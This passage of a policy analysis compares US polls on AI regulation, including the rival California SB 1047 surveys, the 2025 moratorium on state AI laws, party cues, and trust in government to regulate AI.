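The 2025 respondents considered the objection that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. Between 74% and 81% still found the arguments in favour convincing, according to the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM). The Program for Public Consultation notes that more than a hundred countries supported a ban at the time, but the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and several other military powers did not. Majorities of both parties therefore favoured a treaty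 that the US government didn't support.

### Inspections, money and national control

Maryland's 2024 questions come closest to testing whether Americans would accept foreign inspections at home. The AI treaty would have required members to disclose information and admit inspectors, and the weapons treaty would have let a UN agency inspect members' weapons systems. At least 71% of Republicans favoured each treaty. These results and the one on arms treaties with Russia suggest that inspections in general don't put most Republicans off.

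But respondents may have pictured inspectors visiting other countries. The AI question referred to "nations' large-scale AI projects", while private companies own the most advanced American models. It didn't specify that foreign officials might examine OpenAI's or Google's unreleased models, which would raise concerns about trade secrets and spying as well as sovereignty. The Maryland survey also didn't test whether people would still want an agency that inspected American laboratories if China refused to let it in.

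None of the questions discussed here specified what an agency would cost or who would pay for it, and none asked whether the United States should obey a rule that other members had adopted over its objections. The Fox News question came closest to testing support for national control because it offered independence as the alternative to coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. But it didn't describe what coordination would require, so respondents could have had in mind anything from sharing test results to accepting a foreign veto over the release of an American model.

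## Rival polls of California's SB 1047

National polls on AI rules differ in their samples, dates, proposals and wording, so it is hard to tell how much the wording matters. In the summer of 2024, opposing groups polled Californians about a single bill, SB 1047, and found support ranging from 28% to 77%.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety plan, test whether their models could cause catastrophic harm, and be able to shut them down. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), it covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have let the attorney general sue developers. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

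### From May to September

In May, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the first of these polls, which found 77% support, The American Prospect reports. The survey, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), covered 800 likely voters drawn from the voter file and interviewed by phone and online. Respondents were told that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and "add reasonable safeguards" if a system could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. They were given no argument against the proposal.

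AIPI polled 1,000 Californians about SB 1047 on 9 July, giving them arguments from both sides. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports 59% in favour and 20% opposed. AIPI polled another 1,000 on 4 and 5 August, and its *Poll* reports 65% in favour and 25% opposed.

A few days later, the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports 28% in favour and 46% opposed. Respondents read about fines on small startups and "orders from state bureaucrats".

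Two more polls came out while the bill was on Newsom's desk. YouGov polled 1,136 registered voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action, another of the bill's sponsors, using nearly the same description of the bill as in May. The *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows 78% in favour. For the other poll, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. They polled 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September, and AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% in favour and 25% opposed.

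| Poll (2024) | Support | Oppose | Democrats in support | Republicans in support | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 77% | no figure | 82% | 73% | +9 |
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% | 71% | 44% | +27 |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% | 72% | 57% | +15 |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber, August | 28% | 46% | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Economic Security Project Action, September, national | 78% | 12% | 85% | 71% | +14 |
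| Colson and Ball, September | 62% | 25% | 68% | 53% | +15 |

Among independents, support was 73% in May, 51% in July, 62% in early August and 58% in the Colson–Ball poll.

The answer options differed too. AIPI's July poll had 22% "not sure", and the Chamber's had 26% "neutral". Leaving out the people in the middle gives

$$\frac{59}{59+20} = 0.75 \qquad \frac{65}{65+25} = 0.72 \qquad \frac{62}{62+25} = 0.71 \qquad \frac{28}{28+46} = 0.38$$

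for July, early August, the Colson–Ball poll and the Chamber's poll. AIPI's own wording and the wording that a critic helped to write gave nearly the same answer. The Chamber's result is more than 30 points lower, although its poll took place within a week of AIPI's second one, when the bill's text was the same. Public opinion can hardly have moved that far in a few days, so the cause is almost certainly the question.

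### The Chamber's question against the bill

According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), legislators amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, after the Chamber's poll. The poll question should therefore be compared with the 3 July version.

Respondents first read that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". This had some basis, because the July version created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers' compliance. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that developers would have designed the details of their own safety plans. The division would therefore not have decided how to build a model. The August amendments replaced the division with a smaller board that would update the bill's thresholds and issue guidance.

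The next clause, on "small startup companies", departs furthest from the bill's text. The bill already had its $100 million threshold in mid-July, when Fortune (2024) described it, and The American Prospect put that threshold above the estimated training cost of any known model. The final version would have applied to a company that adapted someone else's covered model only if the company spent more than $10 million on the work. A startup with rich investors might spend that much, but few voters would think of it as small.

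The phrase "tens of millions of dollars" in fines is easier to defend, since a developer that has spent $100 million on one model could conceivably face a penalty of that size. But the penalty sounds far harsher to a reader who imagines a handful of programmers paying it.

The question tied the fines to disobeying orders from bureaucrats, which matches neither the July version of the bill nor the amended one. The bill placed duties on developers and let the attorney general bring a civil action. According to Brookings, the July version let him sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had happened, and the amendments limited suits to cases where a critical harm had occurred or was imminent.

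In the last clause, respondents read that "some say" such rules could drive companies out of the state or the country. This was a prediction, so it cannot be checked against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) later publicised a study by Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave. But the law would have applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not have escaped it just by moving its headquarters. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that they did not believe there would be an exodus.

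More seriously, the question left out safety tests, catastrophic harm and every argument in the bill's favour. Respondents learned that the bill would create an agency and fine startups. Just before the question, they had read an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

### AIPI's July question against the bill

AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". This was a fair summary of the bill's purpose, but it made the bill look milder than it was. It left out the Frontier Model Division and the attorney general's power, in the version at the time, to sue before any harm occurred. When AIPI asked about the division separately, 53% of respondents supported it, but only 36% of Republicans did.

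The supporters' arguments mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, both part of the bill's definition of critical harm. The opponents' arguments were that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Respondents read the opponents' arguments after the supporters', which may have helped the opponents. The question also omitted the $100 million threshold, so respondents had no information to correct the claim about small developers.

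But respondents also read that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which criticizes their motives without giving a reason to vote against the bill. The accusation came right after a sentence on biological weapons, so it may have made the opponents look careless.

Some of the opponents' better arguments were missing, including several that a voter who cared about AI safety could accept. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. Other critics thought the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology, an objection that appears in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. The AI Alliance, an industry group quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, called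 the requirements technically infeasible.

AIPI's question was therefore somewhat favourable to the bill, while the Chamber's described a different bill.

### Technology workers

AIPI's July release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, highlighted tech workers because the industry's lobbyists were leading the opposition. Among tech workers, 64% supported the bill and 17% opposed it. Among everyone else, 58% supported it.

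AIPI doesn't report how many technology workers it polled, but the published percentages are consistent with roughly one respondent in ten, or about 100 people. With AIPI's weighting, a group that small has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. The group could also include anyone who considers their job to be in tech, from AI engineers to recruiters. The poll is reasonable evidence that technology workers were not solidly against the bill, but it can't show that they liked it more than other Californians did.

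Technology workers were more likely than others to support the Frontier Model Division (71% compared with 51%) but less likely to support compulsory tests for catastrophic capabilities (60% compared with 68%). They were also more likely to oppose the tests (23% compared with 9%). AIPI's release gives higher support for the tests, 73% of all voters and 70% of technology workers, but in the full tables those figures are for the emergency shutdown requirement.

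### Accusations and replies

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called the Chamber's question "manipulative" and told The American Prospect that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that opposition was only 46%. The magazine, whose article was sympathetic to the bill, also reported that the Chamber had given the result to a Politico newsletter before publishing the questions.

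Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, said the question came directly from language in the bill, and she highlighted the passages on financial penalties. Her answer addresses the fines but doesn't explain why the question mentioned small startups or left out the bill's safety tests.

Wiener also used the term "push poll", which strictly means a smear campaign disguised as a survey. The Chamber's poll was a real survey with a loaded question, and it is useful as a measure of how voters might react if they heard only the opponents' advertising.

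The strategist thought AIPI's question was much fairer but conceded that people could argue about which arguments it should have used. AIPI acknowledges that its earlier polls had drawn criticism, and Colson responded by writing the next one with Ball.

### The jointly written question

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, called this poll an adversarial collaboration, the researchers' term for a study that opponents design together. The two sides agree on the method before they see the result, so the losing side can't easily blame the wording afterwards.

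Colson and Ball's respondents read that the bill would set new requirements for developers of large AI models, "including implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance". It would also create a state board to regulate the models and let the attorney general bring civil actions. Opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry, especially by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Supporters argued that future models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the state had to make sure developers took precautions.

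This wording dropped the phrase "fear mongering" and told respondents about the board and the lawsuits. Support was still 62%. This counters the charge that AIPI got its majorities by misdescribing the bill or caricaturing its critics, because a knowledgeable opponent had accepted the description and support among people with an opinion was within 4 points of both earlier AIPI polls.

Ball helped word the questionnaire, but the respondents still came from online panels, the type of sample AIPI normally uses, and a shared questionnaire doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample. Ball also spoke only for himself. The argument he agreed to, about open-source AI and concentrated power, is more abstract than the one the Chamber chose for its own question, about lost jobs and companies leaving, and a question can be fair without including the argument that would work best in a campaign.

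Later questions in the same poll suggest that support could shrink. After a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When respondents read which public figures were on each side, along with a further argument from each, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then 15, though these figures aren't strictly comparable because the later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they backed the bill.

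Even careful wording can't reveal an opinion that people didn't have before the interview. Neither AIPI's July questionnaire nor the Chamber's asked whether respondents had heard of SB 1047, and probably few had. In AIPI's poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it and 38% weren't sure. A moment later, 60% called the bill "just right" in a question that didn't offer "not sure" as an answer.

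Reactions to the August amendments also suggest that people weren't following the details. In early August, AIPI found that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, while 17% preferred liability afterwards. Colson took this as a rejection of the changes proposed by the AI company Anthropic. Legislators then gave Anthropic much of what it wanted by limiting when the attorney general could sue. AIPI's next poll, in late August, found 70% support, according to The American Prospect. That poll opened with the same summary as in July, so respondents may not have known that the bill had become weaker.

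Whether more respondents favored state or federal action depended on how the question was worded. When the Chamber asked where policies for safe AI were "best addressed", 51% chose the federal level and 25% the state. Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47% agreed, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI.

### Whether wording moved Republicans more

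Support ranged from 44% to 73% among Californian Republicans and from 68% to 82% among Democrats. The highest figures in both parties came from the May poll, which included no argument against the bill. The three AIPI polls with a published party split, including the joint one, averaged 70% among Democrats, 12 points lower than in May, and 51% among Republicans, 22 points lower.

Republicans seem to have reacted more strongly to the opponents' arguments, which were mostly about business and government, but the evidence is thin. The 10-point difference between the two drops is about as large as its margin of error, and the May poll recruited its respondents differently. The fall in the party gap from +27 in July to +15 in August could also be chance, since a change between two samples of that size has a margin of error of about 17 points.

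Comparisons within one survey are more reliable. In the national YouGov poll, 90% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans first said that Newsom should sign the bill. They then read that the bill would also create a "publicly owned and operated cloud computing center", and support for signing fell by 5 points among Democrats and by 12 among Republicans, to 59%. Support fell by 13 points among conservatives, 7 among moderates and 5 among liberals, according to Economic Security Project Action.

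The computing centre was a real part of the bill, so that drop reflects the policy as well as the wording. Party gaps varied widely across the provisions in AIPI's July poll. Support for an emergency shutdown capability was 79% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans, a gap of 9 points, while support for the Frontier Model Division was 32 points higher among Democrats. SB 1047 could therefore look bipartisan or partisan depending only on which provisions a poll described.

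Democrats moved too. The Chamber published no party figures, but its total sets a limit. If Democrats made up about 47% of its sample, the share that AIPI's July results imply for its own, then even with no support from anyone else, 28% overall would mean that at most

$$\frac{28}{0.47} \approx 60$$

per cent of Democrats backed the bill. The true figure must have been well below that, because some Republicans and independents surely supported it. In the joint poll, 68% of Democrats did.

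Democrats also moved more than Republicans when Colson and Ball named the bill's supporters and opponents. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, and London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco. The supporters included a large trade union, the Los Angeles Times and Elon Musk. Between the question on arguments and the one with names, agreement with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats and rose from 46% to 47% among Republicans, shrinking the party gap from +15 to +3. The arguments changed too, so the names may not explain the whole shift, but opposition from prominent Democrats is the most likely reason that agreement fell only among Democrats.

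## Politicians, party cues and the fight over state AI laws

SB 1047 was one state's attempt to regulate the largest AI models. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws that regulate AI. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. The moratorium was part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House of Representatives narrowly passed on 22 May. A state that regulated AI anyway would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure.

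The moratorium allows an unusually direct comparison between voters and politicians, because a pollster asked voters about it a few weeks before senators voted.

### What voters think of preemption

Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, led a coalition of 77 organisations against the ten-year moratorium and commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters from the firm Echelon Insights. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, even though the bill was Trump's.

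Other questions in the same poll produced much larger Republican majorities. When one question mentioned that a ban could roll back protections for children, 68% of Republicans said Congress should not prohibit state regulation. In another, 78% agreed that, with AI moving so fast, "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The published wordings contain no argument for the moratorium, such as the cost to companies of following fifty different sets of rules. The 50% figure is the safest of the three because it comes from the question closest to the actual provision.

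A year later, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose among three arrangements for regulating AI. The Annenberg survey of February and March 2026 had asked all adults a simpler question, whether the federal government or the states "should take the lead" on regulating AI.

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who should take the lead (Annenberg, spring 2026)** | | | | |
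| Federal government | 52% | 57% | 47% | +10 |
| State governments | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Not sure | 33% | 28% | 37% | −9 |
| **What states may do (AI Policy Institute, June 2026)** | | | | |
| Regulate until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% | +7 |
| Set their own rules indefinitely | 20% | 19% | 20% | −1 |
| Not regulate AI at all | 16% | 16% | 20% | −4 |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | −2 |

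The AI Policy Institute adds the first two of its options together and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. But half of the sample chose an arrangement in which states regulate only until Congress acts. Adding that half to the 16% who would bar states now gives

$$50 + 16 = 66$$

per cent who seem willing to let a federal law replace state ones at some point. A company lobbying for a single national standard could quote the 66% as fairly as its opponents quote the 70%. The two totals overlap because the largest group of voters agrees with part of each side's position.

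The institute also calls full preemption, at 16%, the weakest proposal it tested. But not regulating AI developers got only 8%, in a question with just one other option. Preemption was one of three options, which lowered its share, but 16% is low enough that a more favorable format would probably not produce a majority.

Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to want federal leadership in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, which is more than chance would easily explain. Most of that difference comes from people who had no answer. Among those who chose a level of government, the federal share was

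$$\frac{57}{57+15} = 0.79 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{47}{47+15} = 0.76$$

for Democrats and Republicans. Republicans have a reputation for preferring state power, but in this poll they were no keener than Democrats on having the states lead.

### Federal leadership without preemption

A majority can want the federal government to lead and still reject preemption, because federal law often sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states require employers to pay more. A federal AI law could do the same by requiring safety tests everywhere and leaving states free to add other rules, such as limits on chatbots for children. Under preemption, the federal rule is also a maximum. In the Echelon poll, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an answer that Annenberg's question did not offer.

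The 2025 moratorium went further than a maximum, since it would have stopped states from regulating without putting any federal rule in their place. People who want strong federal rules have good reason to oppose that, so the 59% who opposed the moratorium may include many who would accept preemption as part of a real federal safety law. The middle option in the AI Policy Institute's question comes closest to measuring this, but it didn't describe the federal law. Voters' willingness to give up their state's rules might depend on how strict that law is.

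The same distinction reconciles Common Sense Media's result with the California Chamber of Commerce's poll, in which twice as many people preferred federal policies on safe AI as preferred state ones. Both results are probably right, but neither shows what the public would think of a bill that both created a federal standard and cancelled state laws.

In 2026 the debate turned to such a bill. In May, Politico reported that the White House was planning a federal AI framework to advance Trump's pro-industry priorities, and that Democrats already opposed it. In Politico's own poll, Trump voters were more optimistic than Harris voters about AI and the administration's plans for it, but they were sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, who helped write the joint SB 1047 poll and was later the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico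 that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

### Ninety-nine votes to one

In July 2025, hours before passing Trump's bill, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans controlled the chamber and nearly all of them voted for removal, so politicians had not simply divided over AI by party. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists who run polls at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, report that 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the measure, as had state attorneys general and legislators from both parties. The fight was mostly among Republicans, who disagreed over whether to protect the industry or the states' power to make their own laws.

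But senators agreed less than the vote suggests. The moratorium clearly had supporters, since Republican leaders had spent the preceding days revising the bill to win over reluctant senators. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters had little to gain by voting for it. The House vote in May is no better as a measure, because members were also voting on taxes and spending, so someone who disliked the moratorium could still support the bill.

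Voting against preemption also does not imply support for regulating AI. Governors and attorneys general have an interest in keeping their powers, whatever the subject. A senator could defend a state's right to pass an AI law while hoping that no state would pass one. The 99 to 1 vote is good evidence that leaders do not divide by party on every AI question, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they agree on safety tests, licensing or a federal agency.

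Eichen and colleagues argue that the senators were in line with public opinion. In their April 2025 poll, 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. They describe the parties as "of one mind", which overstates the agreement given the 12-point gap. They also found no significant effect of party after adjusting for ideology, race, education and other traits. But adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between partisans, since most Republicans are conservative and most Democrats are not. The result shows that liberal Republicans and liberal Democrats have similar views on AI regulation, but there are few liberal Republicans.

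### Asking officials directly

In a roll call, politicians have to take a side on a whole bill at a time someone else chose. Surveys don't have this problem, but few politicians answer them.

*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey here. The researchers surveyed elected officials of counties, towns and townships, 524 in mid-2022 and a separate sample of 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. The share of Republican officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats rose from 75% to 84%.

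In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report a more detailed survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed all 7,355 legislators they could reach and heard from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%. Roughly 43 replies came from Democrats and 84 from Republicans.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local officials (Hatz and colleagues)** | | | |
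| Government should regulate AI, 2022 | 75% | 43% | +32 |
| Government should regulate AI, 2023 | 84% | 68% | +16 |
| **State legislators, 2021–22 (Jacobson and colleagues)** | | | |
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | +6 |
| Support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | +9 |
| Prefer formal regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% | +29 |
| **The public, April 2025 (Eichen and colleagues)** | | | |
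| Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | +12 |

Officials in both surveys agreed more about the dangers of AI than about how to respond. Local officials of the two parties had similar expectations about nearly all of AI's effects, except that Republicans expected worse effects on health and quality of life. Among state legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But only 38% of Republican legislators wanted formal regulation, while 53% preferred less formal government oversight and 8% preferred to let the industry regulate itself.

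The party gap on formal regulation is 29 points among legislators, while the gap on strict regulation is 12 points among the public. This fits the claim that leaders are further apart than the public. But the survey included so few legislators that the margin of error on their gap is about 17 points, even if those who replied were a random selection. The 17-point difference between the two gaps could therefore be due to chance, or to the questions' different wording and dates. A survey of this size could also easily miss a real party gap of 10 or 15 points.

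By 2023 the gap among local officials was 16 points, close to the gaps of 12 and 13 points that the University of Maryland found among voters in early 2024 on testing AI programs and creating a federal agency. This suggests that local officials were about as divided as voters, although the questions differed. It is less certain that the officials' gap had narrowed from 32 points, as it appears to have done. The change exceeds the 11-point margin of error for the raw percentages, but Hatz and colleagues did not find it statistically significant in a regression that used the full range of answers and corrected for the number of questions tested.

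Their regressions show more clearly which policies divide officials. Each official rated policies on a five-point scale. After adjusting for age, education and the character of the place they represented, Republicans rated rules to keep AI systems safe, robust and fair about 0.6 points lower than Democrats did. They rated higher corporate taxes 1.3 points lower and a universal basic income 1.7 points lower. The analysis found no party difference on stricter data privacy rules. All of these policies were presented as responses to AI, but officials split most widely over taxes and welfare, as they would have before ChatGPT.

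Voters may be doing the same. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's views on AI and jobs aligned with their party. The study covered policies such as retraining and financial help for workers who have to change industry, similar to those that divided local officials. This is evidence against the claim that voters agree on AI, but it concerns public spending more than the control of AI models.

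Neither survey of officials covers members of Congress, and both predate Trump's return to office. More than half of the local officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and many of their answers may therefore have been as tentative as the public's.

### Votes in the states

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four state bills from committee to final vote. In 2019, Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to let anyone inspect how the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial works. The original bill had also required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was a bias problem, and the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept the transparency requirement. Bail companies, whose business the software threatened, had backed the bill.

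In Illinois, legislators from both parties voted in 2019 to require employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. It contained no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

Colorado provides the closest comparison, because its legislature took up two bills a year apart. The first, in 2021, required insurers to check their pricing software for discrimination. Ten insurance associations testified against it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and it passed on a party-line vote. The second bill, which restricted facial recognition by police and schools, was arguably stricter because it paused new purchases. But six academics supported it, only two industry witnesses testified against it, and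 it passed with Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

From these cases Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI has no fixed place in party politics. A bill becomes partisan when its sponsors describe the problem as one the parties already fight over, such as racial discrimination, when it relies on strong regulation, or when familiar opponents take opposite sides. Sponsors who know this can instead present the same software as a question of secrecy. All four bills became law, so the choice of cases probably makes this account look stronger than it is. Bills that died in committee may have divided the parties more.

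Voters look less divided on AI bias than their representatives. In Maryland's 2025 survey, 84% of Republicans supported testing AI programs for unintended bias, a slightly higher share than among Democrats. In Colorado, Republican legislators voted as a bloc against a milder requirement that insurers do their own testing. This may be partly because Maryland's respondents were asked about "unintended" bias in many kinds of decision and, unlike legislators, didn't hear from insurance companies in their districts.

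More recent evidence from the states is mixed. WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* reports that in the 2026 session legislators of both parties in most states wanted to regulate AI and restrain data centres. But Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* finds that the states introducing the most AI bills tend to lean Democratic or have Democratic governors. Those states are also younger or richer than average, and a count of bills can't separate the effect of party from that of having more technology companies to regulate, or show who votes for the bills.

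### How a party cue works

If voters were learning their views of AI from politicians, any disagreement among leaders would eventually appear in the polls. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands. For example, when voters with no firm opinion on an export bill hear that Trump supports it, his supporters back it too, perhaps because they think he shares their values and has better information, or perhaps because they want to be on his side. Democrats become suspicious of the bill.

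Researchers measure the effect of a cue by giving random groups the same proposal with and without an endorsement, then comparing the groups' support. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports such an experiment on a range of issues, in which people moved towards positions they learned Trump held. When an issue mattered to them personally, Republicans were less willing to follow him towards a liberal position but more willing to follow him towards the usual conservative one.

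Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which a party's endorsement moved its supporters much less when they also learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced the party's position.

Neither study was about AI, but both are relevant to it. Most people do not rank AI among the issues they care about most, which leaves them open to cues from politicians. But opponents of preemption can point out that AI companies wanted the moratorium, and Robison's results suggest that this would weaken the effect of an endorsement from Trump. Opponents who want to keep Republican voters on the states' side would therefore do better to talk about lobbying than about Trump.

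One AI experiment comes close to testing a party cue. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), researchers told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, then measured their views on AI regulation to see whether partisans would ignore misbehaviour by their own side. Among other things, they asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In a group of 1,477 respondents who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, 41% said yes. But the researchers linked each party to a misuse of AI, not to a position on AI policy, so the experiment can't show whether voters would follow a leader who endorsed or opposed a moratorium.

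Ordinary polls that name a politician, such as Morning Consult's question about Trump negotiating with China, can't isolate the effect of the name because every respondent sees it. The joint poll on SB 1047 comes closer. Democrats' agreement with the bill's supporters fell after they read that prominent Democrats opposed the bill, but the arguments they were shown also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the party cue alone.

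Preemption offers a rough test of whether voters follow party cues. Trump's bill had included a moratorium on state AI laws, and by June 2026 his supporters had had more than a year to hear about it. If they had followed his cue, far more Republicans than Democrats would have wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The shares were 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats, a gap that could be due to chance. Perhaps most Republicans did not know Trump's position, or knew it and disagreed. Because their leaders were divided, they may also have been following a party cue from the 17 Republican governors who took the other side.

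### Trust in the government follows the president

Party loyalty has a much clearer effect on whom people trust to regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than their own country, while 33% of Republicans trusted the EU.

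A survey taken under one president can't show whether Republicans trust any American government more or only Trump's. Pew's figures on confidence in the government cover two presidencies, and the party with more confidence switched between 2024 and 2026. The table groups the figures by whether the respondent's party held the presidency.

| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | February 2026 |
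|---|---|---|
| President's party | 54% (Democrats) | 61% (Republicans) |
| Other party | 70% (Republicans) | 74% (Democrats) |

In both years the president's party had more confidence in the government on AI than the other party did, by 16 points and then 13. But lack of confidence rose by 7 points in the president's party and 4 points in the other party, so confidence also fell somewhat for reasons unrelated to which party held the presidency. In both years, fewer than half of the president's party had more than a little confidence.

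Attitudes to the technology moved in the same direction. Anderson and Bishop report that in 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the two parties were nearly level, at 50% and 51%. Democratic concern had been rising since 2021, when it was 31%, so the change of president can't be the whole cause.

*Support for AI Development* (2024), which measures opinion daily, dates the shift more exactly, to December 2024, when Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support and stayed ahead. It suggests that partisans may favour a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. Trump had been elected by then but not inaugurated, so people can't have been reacting to anything he did in his second term. They may have been reacting to what they expected of him, or to the technology executives then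 associated with him. Only a future change in the president's party could show whether the two parties' positions reverse again.

Low trust does not seem to make people want less federal regulation. In the same weeks that 74% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government on AI, 57% told Annenberg that the federal government should lead. The two surveys had different samples, but if both figures are about right, then at least

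$$74 + 57 - 100 = 31$$

per cent of Democrats wanted leadership from a government they did not expect to do the job well. They may have been thinking of the federal government as a permanent institution in one survey and of the Trump administration in the other. A poll question that mentions "the government" leaves respondents to decide which of these it means, and the answer probably depends on their party.

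### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In December 2025, Navigator Research, whose advisers include progressive strategists, found that 23% of registered voters trusted Democrats more to handle it and 25% trusted Republicans more. Most of the rest trusted neither party or didn't know. In late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, AP-NORC found that 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could do a good job. Neither party had gained a measurable advantage after nine months of data centre protests, safety incidents and argument over regulation.

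Trump did slightly better than his party, but still poorly. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI. That is smaller than the share of Americans who identify as or lean Republican, so a good number of them must have withheld approval.

Party gaps on AI policy may have stayed small because voters who trust neither party on an issue have less reason to adopt either party's position. The gaps could widen if a party made AI an environmental issue or a contest with China. In AP-NORC's survey, Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to protecting workers and to innovation, but they differed more over limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

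According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), some Democrats made data centres a central part of their campaigns in the November 2026 midterms, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas. In the network's exit poll of thousands of voters, more than half called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, both nationally and in every close Senate race.

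Most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but that doesn't mean the issue won the Democrats those votes. Democrats had been the more opposed party all year, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Republican voters provide stronger evidence that few people switched sides, because most of them also opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. When so few people will switch parties over an issue, agreement between the parties' voters puts little pressure on politicians.

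## Left–right ideology tested directly, in the United States and abroad

Survey results reported by party reflect both ideology and loyalty to a party and its leader. Researchers can try to separate the two by measuring ideology directly, ideally in several countries with different parties in power, but few have done this for AI rules.

### A seven-country experiment

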